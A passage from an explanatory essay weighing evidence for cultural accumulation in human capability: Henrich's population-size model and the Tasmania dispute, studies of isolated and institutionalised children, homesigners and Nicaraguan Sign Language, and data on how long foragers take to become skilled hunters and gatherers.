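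More generally, the cultural explanation predicts that, among people with equally good brains, larger and better-connected groups will keep more complex technology. This only partly distinguishes it from an explanation based on brainpower, because a larger group also contains more potential inventors. But brainpower alone gives no reason to expect a small group to lose useful tools it already has, or to go thousands of years without reinventing them.

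### Why numbers might matter

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, modeled the prediction. The simple retention formula, S = a / (1 − f), leaves out the number of learners, but in Henrich's model this number can determine whether a skill improves or decays.

Everyone in each generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the previous one. Most learners end up worse than that expert, but a few do better through luck or experiment, and a large group is more likely to include one of those few. The model uses four quantities:

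- N is the number of learners.
- α is how far the most common result falls short of the expert's skill.
- β is how widely the learners' results vary.
- ε is a constant, about 0.577, that comes from the assumed distribution of results. This is the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve in which very good results are more common than equally bad ones.

The change in average skill follows in three steps:

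1. In a group of N people, the best person is expected to be β ln N above the average.
2. People who copy the best person end up, on average, α − βε below that person. The few very good results make this gap smaller than α.
3. The new average therefore differs from the old one by the expert's lead minus the learners' shortfall:

change in average skill = β ln N − (α − βε) = −α + β(ε + ln N)

The skill holds steady when this equals zero, which gives the smallest group that can maintain it:

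N* = exp(α/β − ε)

The table shows what happens to three skills of different difficulty, with changes measured in units of β.

| Difficulty (α/β) | Learners needed (N*) | Change per generation with 4,000 learners | Change with 800 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83 | +3.9 | +2.3 |
| 7 | 616 | +1.9 | +0.3 |
| 8 | 1,674 | +0.9 | −0.7 |

If the number of learners falls from 4,000 to 800, the two easier skills keep improving, but more slowly, while the hardest begins to decay. Henrich expects the decay to continue until people are left with a simpler version that 800 learners can sustain. A talented person may occasionally recover the old technique, but the next generation loses it again.

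Variation among learners helps, because some of their mistakes turn out to be improvements. Group size has a weaker effect than one might expect, since doubling the group adds only about 0.7β to each generation's progress, and each additional unit of difficulty multiplies the required group size by about 2.7. The group size, N, includes everyone who can learn from the same experts, not just the people in one camp or village, so regular visits and trade between groups can make it much larger.

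### What Tasmania lost

Henrich designed the model to explain the loss of technology in Tasmania. People walked there about 34,000 years ago, when it was joined to Australia. Between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago the rising sea cut them off, and the strait grew to about 200 kilometers wide. About 4,000 people lived on the island when Europeans arrived. Henrich estimates that about 800 of them were learning any one skill, leaving out children and older people and assuming that men and women learned different skills.

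According to Henrich, the Tasmanians of that time had only about 24 kinds of tools. They hunted with one-piece spears, rocks and throwing clubs, and wore wallaby skins over their shoulders, while people across the strait had fitted possum-skin cloaks, nets, boomerangs and spear-throwers. A site called Rocky Cape had one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago and one for every 15 about 3,000 years later, after which bone tools disappeared. Fish bones vanished from Tasmanian sites by about 3,800 years ago, and Europeans later reported that Tasmanians were disgusted by the idea of eating fish. Stone tools gradually improved over the same period, which fits the model if they were easier to learn to make.

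Perhaps Tasmanians gave up tools that were no longer worth making in a cool maritime climate. Henrich replies that the people of Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, lived in a colder but otherwise similar place and used nets, bows, sewn clothing and barbed fishing spears. Their bone-tipped arrows took 14 steps and seven different tools to make. There were at least twice as many Fuegians as Tasmanians, and they kept in touch with people farther north. The comparison is good evidence against climate as the whole explanation, though the two places could have differed in many other ways.

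The anthropologist Wendell Oswalt counted the distinct parts in the food-getting tools of 23 foraging peoples. The Tasmanians tied for the fewest with the Tiwi, about 5,500 people on two islands off northern Australia who had little contact with the mainland. The Tiwi lived in the tropics, so a cool climate cannot explain their low count.

In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), Vaesen, Collard and colleagues reject this account of Tasmania. The model predicts that the most difficult skills will be lost first. But they say that bone points are the only type of artifact Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. Tasmanians went on making woven baskets, waterproof shelters and bark canoes, which were all harder to make. Vaesen and colleagues call the canoes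 seaworthy, while Henrich describes them as crude rafts that women often had to swim beside and pull.

*The empirical case against the "demographic turn" in Palaeolithic archaeology* (Collard, Vaesen and colleagues, 2016) traces Henrich's statement that mainland Aboriginal people had "hundreds" more tools than Tasmanians to a rough guess from the 1970s about several mainland groups combined. It is also uncertain whether Tasmanians once fished and then stopped, because the old fish bones may have come from the stomachs of butchered seals. Much of Henrich's list consists of things Tasmanians had "lost, or never developed", but the absence of boomerangs, for example, is evidence of loss only if Tasmanians once made them.

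Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2016) replied to Vaesen and colleagues in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*. They left Tasmania for a separate paper, but said that bone tools must be considered as part of a larger set of skills. Wear marks suggest that people used some of these tools to make warm clothing, so simple bone points could have disappeared because people stopped practicing that much harder craft. This is plausible, but Tasmania is a weaker case than its fame suggests, because although the islanders certainly stopped making bone tools, we can't be confident that their technology as a whole declined.

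### Islands, farmers and foragers

There are many more cases from Pacific islands. When the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers studied the Torres Islands of northern Vanuatu in the early 20th century, the islanders had only flimsy bamboo catamarans, which were no use for fishing or reaching other island groups. Their ancestors must have arrived in something better, and the islanders still had the materials to build it. Rivers's evidence does not show why the skill disappeared.

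Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd tested the prediction on ten fisher-farmer societies in Oceania. Larger populations had more complex toolkits, according to Vaesen and colleagues. Islands suit this kind of test because the sea makes it easier to tell who could learn from whom, but ten societies are a small sample. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, found the same pattern among 40 farming and herding groups, even after accounting for environmental risk. Neither study separated the effect of population size from that of specialization. A large society can support full-time potters or smiths, who may make better things because they practice more rather than because they have more experts to copy.

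The evidence from hunter-gatherers is much less favorable. Vaesen and colleagues identified eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one other explanation. Only Kline and Boyd's study and the one on farmers and herders supported population size. Of the other six, four found that toolkits were related only to environmental risk, and a fifth found that both risk and how often people moved mattered. According to the risk explanation, people make more elaborate tools where failure to get food is more likely or more dangerous. This fits the Central Inuit, who lived in small groups in a harsh place and had some of the most intricate hunting equipment of any foragers. As *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* notes, the anthropologist Dwight Read had already used small populations with highly complex technology as evidence against Henrich's model.

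Henrich and colleagues reply that the theory concerns how many people share know-how, but most of these studies counted neighboring groups separately even though the groups traded and intermarried. One study of western North America treated nine Shoshone groups as separate populations, as well as the Hupa, Karok and Yurok of northern California, who used the same shell money. The head counts may also be badly wrong. Henrich and colleagues compared the source behind most of the negative results with an older survey for 15 groups, and the two agreed on only one group. The two estimates for the North Foothills Yokuts were 360 and 3,900 people.

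These are serious faults, and random errors in the population figures could easily hide a real effect. Such errors would not create a relationship with risk, though, so risk probably does matter. Henrich and colleagues accept that environmental conditions can shape technology directly. Their reply also makes the theory harder to test, because if a small group has excellent tools, a defender of the theory can always suggest that the group was learning from its neighbors. This may well be true of the Central Inuit, but the claim needs independent evidence of contact.

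*Expanding the causal menu* (2024) reported growing support for the view that risk predicts foragers' toolkits better than population density does. But it relies on the earlier surveys, so it does not resolve the complaint about how those surveys measured population.

Languages may give a cleaner test, because the limits of a community of speakers are easier to see than the limits of tool exchange. Henrich and colleagues cite a study of Polynesian languages in which larger populations gained basic words faster and smaller ones lost them faster. This supports the general idea that a group's size affects what it retains, but losing a word is very different from losing the ability to build a canoe.

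### Do people learn from the best?

Henrich's model assumes that everyone can find and copy the most skilled person. Vaesen and colleagues argue that people in small societies learn mainly from their parents. If everyone copied only a parent, or only the most common behavior, group size would make no difference. If people copied at random, group size would matter only within a certain range.

Henrich had already considered a mixed case where people sometimes copy the best person and otherwise copy their parents. Improvement is slower, but the threshold stays the same. This version assumes that children match their parents' skill on average. If they also lose some skill when copying their parents, the threshold applies roughly to the number of people who copy the best person. If half the group does so, the group would need to be about twice as large to reach the threshold, which makes the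 prediction harder to satisfy but does not remove it.

Henrich and colleagues think people usually learn first from their parents and later from someone more skilled, if they can find one. Among the Aka, foragers of central Africa, people say they learned most skills from a parent, but boys and young men learn hunting from great elephant hunters. Most interviews may miss this second stage. In a larger group, a young person is more likely to meet someone skilled enough to be worth the extra effort of learning from.

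*Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* questions another of the model's assumptions, that skills follow a Gumbel distribution. If they follow an ordinary bell curve instead, group size still has an effect, but a weaker one. Querbes and colleagues compared simulated groups of 10 and 500 people and found that the larger group's advantage faded when the parts of a technique depended heavily on each other and learners only tended to choose better teachers. The advantage was more robust when learners always found the best teacher. *Greater than the sum of its parts?* models separate populations that exchange and combine inventions, and reports that small changes in population can have disproportionately large effects.

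The revival of a lost weaving technique in Tonga gave researchers a rare chance to estimate α and β in real life. The technique had impressed Captain Cook's expedition but disappeared after European contact. People began to reconstruct it from a tattered museum specimen, whereas the Polar Inuit had no example to study. According to Henrich and colleagues, the skills of the women learning the technique did follow a Gumbel distribution, and the estimates suggested that it could easily decay if the teachers weren't skilled enough.

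Laboratory experiments give mixed results. In one, Maxime Derex and colleagues showed groups how to make a simple tool and a more complex, more rewarding one. Small groups were much more likely to lose the complex technique and fall back on the simple one. Other experimenters found that people who could learn from five others maintained knot-tying and image-editing skills better than people who could learn from fewer. But in Christine Caldwell and Ailsa Millen's experiment with paper airplanes, group size made no difference.

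*Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (Fay, De Kleine and colleagues, 2019) describes a larger version of the airplane experiment, with 543 students. The social-learning groups ran for eight generations, and each student studied every plane from the previous generation before making one. With one person in each generation, flights became 1.21 meters longer on average. With two people the gain was a negligible 0.22 meters, and with four people flights became slightly shorter. The larger groups had better planes to copy at the start, but they copied less accurately, perhaps because they had too much to remember.

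In the experiments where larger groups did better, participants could concentrate on the most successful person's work, but in both airplane experiments they had to look at the poor planes too. In daily life, people can usually ignore a bad bow maker. The airplane results therefore do not refute Henrich's model, but they show that having more people to learn from can be a disadvantage when learners can't choose among them efficiently. None of these experiments comes close to testing the difference between 800 and 4,000 learners over thousands of years.

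### Population growth and the late Stone Age

If a group grows past the threshold for a difficult skill, the skill can start improving without any change in people's brains. In 2009 Adam Powell, Stephen Shennan and Mark Thomas used this idea to explain why art, ornaments and more advanced weapons became common at different times in different parts of the world. In their model, people learned first from a parent and then, if possible, from someone more skilled. The population was divided into many small groups, and more movement between them had the same effect as making a single group larger.

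They took Europe's population density at the time these practices became common there as a threshold, used genetic data to estimate when other regions reached it, and compared those dates with the archaeological record. Collard and colleagues report that the dates matched in sub-Saharan Africa, North Africa and the Levant, but not in southern, northern or central Asia. Many of the practices also disappeared from sub-Saharan Africa for a time after 75,000 years ago, although the estimated population density had not fallen below the threshold.

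Later genetic estimates fit even less well. They suggest that the practices first appeared in Africa while populations were shrinking, and reached Europe when numbers there were unusually low. Henrich and colleagues, who include Powell and both his coauthors on the 2009 paper, object that such methods do not separate the size of a population from how much its groups mix. They say the 2009 paper relied only on regions with good evidence of mixing. That is a reasonable defense against the newer estimates, but it leaves fewer regions that can support the original explanation.

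Shellfish remains provide a check on genetic estimates of past population size. When more people gather shellfish, fewer survive long enough to grow large. The archaeologists Richard Klein and Teresa Steele found no change in shellfish size in South Africa until the Later Stone Age, which began roughly 50,000 years ago, so population growth probably does not explain the complex behavior that appeared there earlier. But shell size reflects how heavily people gathered shellfish along one coast, and a small coastal population could still have learned a great deal from people living inland.

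## Feral and severely isolated children

A group can lose a skill when too few people learn it from an expert. A child who learned nothing from anyone would be the extreme case, and would show how much a human brain can achieve without culture. In a study comparing toddlers with apes, Herrmann and colleagues predicted that a child who grew up outside any culture "would develop few distinctively human cognitive skills." If general intelligence mattered more than learning from others, an isolated child would be ignorant but should still reason much better than an ape.

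A fair test would need a healthy baby who was well fed and loved but learned nothing from anyone. That is hardly possible even in principle, because people who love a baby talk, gesture and play with it. In real cases, isolation comes with hunger, beatings or fear, all of which can harm a developing brain. Some of the children may also have been born with a disability, and parents have sometimes abandoned or hidden children for that reason. If such a child never learns to talk, it is very hard to tell why.

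### Wild and hidden children

The best-known story of children raised by animals is probably false. In the 1920s Joseph Singh, who ran an orphanage in Midnapore, Bengal, reported that two girls, Amala and Kamala, aged about two and eight, had lived with wolves. He wrote that they walked on all fours, ate raw meat and howled. Amala died in 1921. Singh said that Kamala learned to walk upright and speak a few dozen words before she died in 1929. He was the only source for the story. He first wrote that a man living in the jungle had given him the girls, but later said he had taken them from the wolves' den himself. The French surgeon Serge Aroles searched the archives and concluded that the story was a hoax.

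Aroles investigated every report of a feral child he could find from 1304 to 1954 and accepted only one as genuine. Marie-Angélique Memmie Le Blanc, a Meskwaki girl from North America, survived in the forests of France from the age of about nine to nineteen and later learned to read and write. But she had already lived among people for about nine years, so her case shows only that someone can recover from long isolation that begins late in childhood.

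Other cases are more reliable, at least about what happened after people found the children.

| Child | Age when found | Earlier life and condition | Learned afterward | Lasting limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victor (France, 1800) | About 12 | Alone in the woods; scarred; no speech | To read a few words, follow instructions and do chores | Never learned to speak |
| Genie (Los Angeles, 1970) | 13 | Alone in a room from about 20 months; underfed; beaten for making noise | Hundreds of words and short phrases | Never mastered ordinary grammar |
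| Anna (Pennsylvania, 1938) | About 6 | Alone in an attic from about five months; underfed; could not walk or talk | To walk, follow instructions and speak in phrases | Still far behind when she died at 10 |
| Isabelle (Ohio, 1938) | About 6 | In a dark room with her deaf mother; rickets; no speech | Speech, reading, arithmetic and ordinary schoolwork | None obvious |
| The Koluchová twins (Czechoslovakia, 1967) | Almost 7 | Locked up together from about 18 months; rickets; very little speech | Speech, ordinary schoolwork and a trade | None obvious |

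Nobody knows how long Victor had been alone, or why. A scar on his throat suggested that someone had tried to kill him, and the psychiatrist Philippe Pinel thought Victor had been intellectually disabled from birth. Jean Itard, a doctor at a school for deaf children, taught Victor for about five years but never tried to teach him to sign, so we can't tell whether Victor was unable to learn any language or only unable to learn to speak.

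Genie's case is much better documented, but it has the same problem. Her father had decided that she was disabled before he shut her away, and psychologists later disagreed about whether he was right. She could recognize a picture from fragments as well as an adult, but still said things like "applesauce buy store" after years of teaching. This suggests that grammar depends more on early experience than some visual skills do. Genie went through several foster homes, at least one of them abusive, and largely stopped speaking.

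Investigators found Anna and Isabelle in the same year and at about the same age, but Isabelle did far better. In two years she made about as much progress as a child normally makes in six. She had spent her early childhood with her mother, who communicated with her by gesture, and she later had more expert teaching than Anna. Anna may also have been disabled.

The twins had each other, and they had lived in a children's home and then with an aunt before their father and stepmother locked them up. The psychologist Jarmila Koluchová followed them for many years. By age 14, both had an IQ of about 100, the average.

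The three children who recovered were all under seven when found, but they had also had company. Early rescue may matter because of sensitive periods, which are stretches of development when an experience has a larger or more lasting effect than it would later. Deaf people provide better evidence of a sensitive period for language, because many grow up in caring homes where nobody signs. The psychologist Rachel Mayberry studied deaf adults who had begun learning American Sign Language late in childhood. Those who had learned English before they lost their hearing understood sign much better than those for whom sign was a first language. Children can therefore learn a new language fairly late if they learned another one early.

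### Children from Romanian orphanages

After Romania's communist government fell in 1989, families abroad adopted many children from the country's overcrowded orphanages. The English and Romanian Adoptees study followed 165 Romanian children who came to Britain before age three and a half, along with 52 children adopted within Britain. About half of the Romanian children were severely underweight when they arrived.

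At 11, the children who had left Romania before they were six months old had an average IQ of just over 100, while those who had left between six months and two years averaged about 86. By their early twenties, even the group that had spent more than six months in institutions was no more likely than the British adoptees to have an IQ below 80. But brain scans of some of these adults showed that recovery was still incomplete. Their brains were about 8.6 percent smaller on average than those of British adoptees. According to *Can Children Catch up from the Consequences of Undernourishment?*, differences in brain structure partly explained the Romanian adoptees' lower IQs and more frequent symptoms of attention-deficit disorder.

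Families did not choose children at random, and children who stayed longer in orphanages may have differed in other ways. The Bucharest Early Intervention Project addressed this problem with a randomized trial. Its researchers recruited 136 children, aged 22 months on average, from six institutions. *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment* reports that a pediatrician first excluded children with genetic syndromes, fetal alcohol syndrome or abnormal head size. The researchers then drew names from a hat to assign each child to a foster family or the usual care. They also recruited 72 children of similar ages who had always lived with their own families.

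At four and a half, the usual-care children had an average IQ of 73, the foster children 81 and the family-raised children 109. Foster care had closed about a fifth of the gap. Because assignment to foster care was random, prior disability is unlikely to explain the eight-point difference. It could explain part of the remaining gap, since children had not been placed in institutions at random.

Children placed in foster care earlier usually did better. At three and a half, those placed before 18 months averaged 94, and those placed after 30 months averaged about 80. This pattern is consistent with a sensitive period, but age at placement was not randomly assigned. Comparisons at later ages probably understate the benefit of foster care, because many children in the usual-care group eventually left the institutions too. According to *Early deprivation disruption of associative learning is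 a developmental pathway to depression*, children in the two groups had spent between 4 and 100 percent of their lives in an institution by about age 12.

The trial is strong evidence that family care improves mental development, but it did not test life without culture. The children in institutions heard Romanian, used manufactured objects and saw adults every day. Above all, they lacked an adult with time for them. Foster families provided affection, conversation and stimulation together, so we cannot tell from the trial which of these made the difference.

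### Number without counting words

Homesigners are deaf people who have had affection and company but no full language. They cannot hear the speech around them and have never had the chance to learn a sign language, so they make up gestures to use with their families. *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding* (Gagne and Coppola, 2017) notes that some homesign systems have regular grammatical structure, including a way of marking the subject of a sentence. Children can therefore invent some grammar without a language to copy. But their relatives never fully share the system and use it only with the homesigner, so nobody passes it on and improves it.

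In *Number without a language model*, Spaepen, Coppola and colleagues tested four Nicaraguan homesigners in their twenties. They had paid jobs and hearing friends, and they could mentally rotate objects as well as their hearing siblings and friends could. None had gone to school regularly. The researchers compared them with four unschooled Spanish speakers and two deaf Americans who were fluent in American Sign Language.

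In one set of tasks, each person had to match a number of disks or knocks, for example by putting out as many disks as the experimenter had. In another, they saw a card for a second or two and then reported how many items were on it.

| Task (% exactly right) | Homesigners | Unschooled Spanish speakers | Deaf American signers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching one to three items | 93 | 100 | 100 |
| Matching more than three | 33 | 91 | 94 |
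| Estimating more than three at a glance | 31 | 34 | 50 |

Homesigners could estimate about as well as the Spanish speakers, but unlike the other two groups, they could not count. Even with unlimited time to look at a card with more than three items, they held up exactly the right number of fingers only 44 percent of the time. They were usually close, as when one described ten sheep with nine fingers.

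Homesigners did understand that a group has an exact number. The experimenter put some objects in a box, showed that number on her fingers, and then stirred the objects, removed one or changed the group in some other way. If the number had stayed the same, homesigners repeated her gesture 97 percent of the time. If it had changed, they never repeated it and nearly always adjusted their fingers in the right direction, but they had no reliable way of working out the new number.

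The Pirahã, an Amazonian people whose language has no exact words for numbers, have similar trouble with larger groups of objects, perhaps because they seldom need exact numbers. That explanation does not work for homesigners, who use money and can tell whether nine ten-unit coins are worth more than a hundred-unit bill. Lack of schooling cannot be the whole reason either, because the unschooled Spanish speakers could count. Spaepen and colleagues leave open whether counting words are essential or whether another part of language or a written tally would be enough.

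Four people is a tiny sample, but the gap on the matching task is too large to dismiss. The division between small and large numbers may be less sharp than it looks. *Delayed First Language Exposure Negatively Impacts Representation of Small Quantities* reports that deaf and hard-of-hearing children who encounter language late also have more trouble with small quantities.

### A language that improved with each cohort

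Before the 1970s, deaf Nicaraguans rarely met each other. According to *The organization of verb meaning in Lengua de Señas Nicaragüense (LSN)*, a school that opened in Managua in 1974 with 25 deaf students had 251 by 1983. The teachers concentrated on Spanish and lip-reading, but the students combined the gestures they had used at home and created Nicaraguan Sign Language. Younger children learned an early form of the language from older ones and made it richer and more regular. In one study of its grammar, children gave different meanings to signs that had been interchangeable. Their peers and younger children adopted the distinction, but adults did not.

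A single child may be able to improve a language but may not have time to build a whole one before the sensitive period ends. If younger children keep arriving, each group can start from the language the last group made. This is cumulative culture on a very short timescale, and researchers could test whether people who learned the richer version could also think in ways the first signers could not.

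*Evidence from an emerging sign language reveals that language supports spatial cognition* (Pyers, Shusterman and colleagues, 2010) compared the first cohort, by then in their thirties, with signers in their twenties who had learned the language about ten years later. Both groups had started learning it at the same age. In the first test, as Yong describes it in *New Nicaraguan sign language shows how language affects thought*, each person stood in a small room with one red wall and watched someone hide a token in a corner. The experimenter then blindfolded them, turned them around until they lost their bearings, and asked where the token was. This is easy for someone who can remember "left of the red wall". The second test used a tabletop model of the room, which the experimenter turned while the person was blindfolded.

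The younger signers did better on both tests. Medical Xpress' *Researchers Find Language Helps People Solve Spatial Problems* (2010) reports that they did as well as typical college students, while the older signers fell between students and children. People who signed left and right more consistently did better when disoriented, and those who more consistently signed the reference point for an object's position did better with the rotated model. A general difference in ability or education would be unlikely to produce such a specific pattern, though the cohorts could still have differed in other ways.

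### Understanding mistaken beliefs

The same cohorts also took a false-belief test, which measures whether someone understands that another person can be wrong. Scientific American describes a series of pictures in which two boys put a toy under a bed, one leaves, and the other moves the toy. The signer then chose between a picture of the returning boy looking under the bed and one of him looking in the new place. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas reported in *Language promotes false-belief understanding* (2009) that adults from the first cohort rarely used signs for mental states such as thinking and knowing, and did badly on the test.

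Two years later, many of the older signers had picked up such signs from younger people, and they did better. Tager-Flusberg (2011), in *False-belief tasks are distinct from theory of mind*, considers this conclusive evidence that language helps cause false-belief understanding. Following the same people over time strengthens the case, but they were not randomly assigned to learn the signs, and more contact with younger signers could have helped in other ways. The result also suggests that adults can gain some abilities from new vocabulary even when they no longer pick up new grammar.

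Gagne and Coppola used a test that needed almost no language. Each participant saw plates holding one, two and four cookies, chose the plate with four, and discovered that those four were fake. A newcomer then came in, and the participant earned money for correctly predicting that the newcomer would choose the plate with four. In a similar test, a matchbox turned out to contain a key.

| Group | Passed cookie test | Passed matchbox test |
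|---|---|---|
| Homesigners | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| First-cohort signers | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Unschooled Spanish speakers | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

The homesigners had no such trouble with tests that didn't involve beliefs. All four knew what picture an experimenter could see from the other side of a table. They also knew that an instant photograph of a toy duck would still show the duck after someone had replaced the toy with a truck. *False belief understanding requires language experience, but its precursor abilities do not* (Gagne, Goico and colleagues, 2018) likewise reports that adult homesigners succeed on tasks like these but show limited understanding of false beliefs.

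Gagne and Coppola conclude that language or education is needed to understand false beliefs, but their samples are too small to establish this. If homesigners had the same 50 percent chance of passing the cookie test as the Spanish speakers, all four would fail about one time in 16. At the Spanish speakers' lower success rate on the matchbox test, all four would fail about 15 percent of the time. Homesigners may also often find that hearing people know things they don't, so they could have assumed that the newcomer already knew about the fakes.

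Begby (2023), in *Theory of mind deficits in language delayed deaf subjects?*, objects to inferring a social impairment from tests like these in people who manage complicated social lives. The Spanish speakers' results support this objection. Half failed the cookie test, but it would be absurd to conclude that half of unschooled adults don't know that other people can be mistaken. These tests probably measure how readily someone reasons about beliefs in an unfamiliar game, which language and schooling may both make easier.

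### Dependence on culture and the capability surge

A strong version of the prediction by Herrmann and colleagues looks doubtful. Homesigners invent structured ways of communicating, take another person's point of view and understand that quantities are exact, even though nobody has taught them a language. But they live among people and learn from them in other ways, so their abilities don't show what would happen without any culture. There is much better evidence that people need cultural input for a full language and for exact counting beyond about three. Consistent spatial language also seems to help adults keep track of where things are. Whether language is necessary for understanding false beliefs is still uncertain.

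Even if a child raised without culture developed hardly any human skills, that would not show that culture caused the rise in human capability. Most mammals make their own vitamin C, but our primate ancestors lost the ability, probably because they ate so much fruit. People now become ill without vitamin C, but that does not make fruit the cause of human success. Similarly, human brains may have come to depend on company and conversation because children always had them.

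Comparing isolated children with ordinary ones also cannot explain the surge. People 100,000 years ago raised their children in families and taught them skills, so those children were not deprived as Genie was. An explanation has to show why some societies with culture became much more capable than earlier societies that also had it.

Counting and Nicaraguan Sign Language provide more relevant evidence. Homesigners have modern brains and use money every day, but they did not invent the counting routine that Spanish-speaking children learn easily. Signers born about ten years apart differed in ability because the younger ones inherited a better language, and genes cannot have changed in that time. This supports the accumulation claim on a small scale. However, all these people were born with brains that could create and learn a language, so we cannot use their abilities to determine when such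 brains evolved or whether a late genetic change made them possible.

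## How long it takes to become a skilled forager

Children depend on other people for food for much longer than young apes do. Chimpanzees feed themselves from about the age of five, when their mothers wean them. In the foraging societies with the most detailed records, children did not produce as much food as they ate until their mid to late teens. Adults have to provide the extra food, and a longer childhood increases the risk of dying before having offspring. Natural selection should favor such a long childhood only if it brings some large benefit later.

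Kaplan, Hill and colleagues (2000), in *A Theory of Human Life History Evolution*, proposed that the benefit is skill. People specialize in foods that are rich but hard to get, such as game and deeply buried roots. Learning to get them takes decades, but skilled adults can feed themselves and several children. This would fit the accumulation claim if foragers learn much of what they know from other people.

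### Food eaten and food produced

Kaplan and colleagues compared modern foragers with wild chimpanzees.

| | Foragers | Chimpanzees |
|---|---|---|
| Survive to age 15 | 60% | 35% |
| Years of life left at 15 | 39 | 15 |
| Mother's age at first birth | 19.7 | 14.3 |
| Months between births | 41 | 67 |
| Food they simply collect, such as ripe fruit | 8% | 95% |
| Food they extract, such as roots and nuts | 32% | 3% |
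| Food they hunt | 60% | 2% |

The food percentages measure calories for people but feeding time for chimpanzees, so they are only roughly comparable, but the difference is still very large.

Kaplan and colleagues had data on food production by age from only three societies: the Aché of Paraguay, the Hiwi of Venezuela and the Hadza. By age 15, children had eaten more than 25 percent of the food they could expect to eat in their lives but had produced less than 5 percent of what they could expect to produce. Chimpanzees produce roughly as much food as they eat at every age after weaning. Nobody measured this directly, but chimpanzees share so little food that each must find about as much as its body needs.

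Adults produce the extra food that covers the deficit humans run before adulthood. From age 18 until death, an Aché man could expect to produce about 21.6 million kilocalories more than he ate, and a Hiwi man about 11.2 million. Women in both societies ate slightly more than they produced, though these figures leave out child care and food preparation. Hadza women produced a surplus, but the Hadza figures imply that everyone ate about 3,400 kilocalories a day, 26 percent more than the Aché, who are larger people. Kaplan and colleagues suspect that this estimate is too high.

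### When a long childhood pays

Kaplan and colleagues also built a mathematical model of how long an animal should develop before it reproduces. Let P be the food it will produce as an adult, t the time it spends developing and μ its yearly risk of death. The best time to stop developing is when:

(dP/dt) / P = μ

Another year of development is worthwhile if it raises adult production by a larger percentage than the chance of dying that year. At the safest ages, that chance is about 1 percent for foragers and 3.5 percent for chimpanzees. At those rates, a year that raised adult production by 2 percent would be worthwhile for a forager but not for a chimpanzee.

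A safer life therefore favors a longer childhood. A longer childhood also favors a safer life, because an animal that has spent years learning valuable skills has more to gain from staying alive. Kaplan and colleagues think that long childhoods, long lives and large brains evolved together for this reason. Hunting may also have made life safer, since people are more likely to share a large carcass, and sharing feeds those who are sick or injured.

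However, P rises whether a child is learning or just growing, and the equation is the same either way, so evidence for learning has to come from observing foragers.

Aché boys of 10 got about 1 percent as much meat per hour of hunting as men in their prime, and 20-year-olds got 25 percent. Among the Hiwi, the figures were 16 and 50 percent. Picking up fallen fruit is much easier, and Aché children under three could do it at 30 percent of the adult rate. A 20-year-old man is nearly full-grown, so the fourfold difference in hunting among the Aché is hard to explain by size. But these figures compare different people at one time rather than following the same people as they age. Older Aché men had grown up in the forest, and Kaplan and colleagues report that men who grew up on reservations hunt less well with traditional weapons.

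### Hunters at 40 sites

Koster, McElreath and colleagues (2020), in *The life history of human foraging*, assembled 23,747 hunting records from 1,821 people at 40 sites. Their model relates what a hunter brings home to his skill, S, and his labor, L:

harvest = S^η × L^β × α

The term α covers other influences, such as companions, dogs and guns, while η and β determine how strongly the harvest depends on skill and labor. Nobody can observe skill directly, so the model infers it from the harvests of people of different ages. At age x, it is:

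S(x) = e^(−mx) × (1 − e^(−kx))^b

Here k is the rate of improvement, m is the rate of decline, and b sets how much the improving part matters.

The average hunter's skill peaked at age 33, but he already had 89 percent of that skill at 18 and did not fall below that level until after 56. Average peaks ranged from about 24 among the Matsigenka of Peru and the Wola of Papua New Guinea to 45 among the Valley Bisa of Zambia. At every site, the peak came after physical maturity.

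Koster and colleagues call the growing part of the formula "knowledge" for simplicity, but it includes strength and anything else that improves with age. The formula therefore does not separate knowledge that grows from strength that fades. Most of the records include a hunter's age but no information about his body or what he knows. The model does separate ability in this broad sense from time spent hunting and help from dogs, guns and companions.

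The age of the peak also depends on how fast people decline, so it is not the age at which learning ends. Setting k at 0.06, m at 0.0096 and b at 1 gives a curve much like the average one, with a peak at 33. Halving m moves the peak to 43, even though people improve at the same rate. Hunters in one society may peak later than those in another just because they stay healthy longer.

These results support Kaplan and colleagues less than the late peak suggests, because most of the improvement comes before 18. But differences in meat may be larger than differences in skill. If η were 2, a hunter with 89 percent of maximum skill would bring home only 79 percent as much meat as one at the maximum. The early part of the curve is also uncertain, because only 7 percent of the records come from people under 20 and about 60 percent come from 147 Aché.

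### What children can gather

Pretelli, Ringen and Lew-Levy analyzed data on 714 children and adolescents from 28 societies in *Foraging complexity and the evolution of childhood* (2022). On average, 5-year-olds produced about 20 percent as much from foraging as 20-year-olds, and 10-year-olds produced about half as much.

Children matched adults at gathering fruit by adolescence, but their returns from game and tubers were still rising quickly at 20. Fish and shellfish fell in between. Pretelli and colleagues explain this with η, the same measure of how much skill matters. Someone with half of another person's skill gets 71 percent as much food if η is 0.5, but only 25 percent as much if η is 2. In their model, there was an 89 percent probability that tubers demand more skill than fruit, and an 86 percent probability that game does. Most of the studies covered only one kind of food, so some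 of the difference between foods may come from the societies studied or the researchers' methods.

Children can sometimes gather a lot of food. A six-year-old Hadza child reportedly collected 7,000 kilocalories of figs in a day. Hagen (2026), in *Menopause Averted a Midlife Energetic Crisis With Help From Older Dependent Children and Parents*, points out that researchers who weigh only the food brought back to camp miss what children eat along the way. When researchers followed Hadza children on their trips, the children often got more food than an adult needs. The accounts for the three societies may therefore exaggerate how dependent children are, at least where fruit is plentiful.

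### Size or experience?

As in Koster and colleagues' model, "skill" in these results combines learning with growth. In *How long does it take to become a proficient hunter?*, Gurven, Kaplan and Gutierrez (2006) tried to separate the two among the Tsimane, who farm and hunt in the Bolivian Amazon. They measured men's strength and asked hunters about every animal they had noticed, chased or killed on 420 trips. They also held archery contests and asked people to identify animal tracks from drawings. None of the participants had been to school, so younger men had not missed hunting practice because of it.

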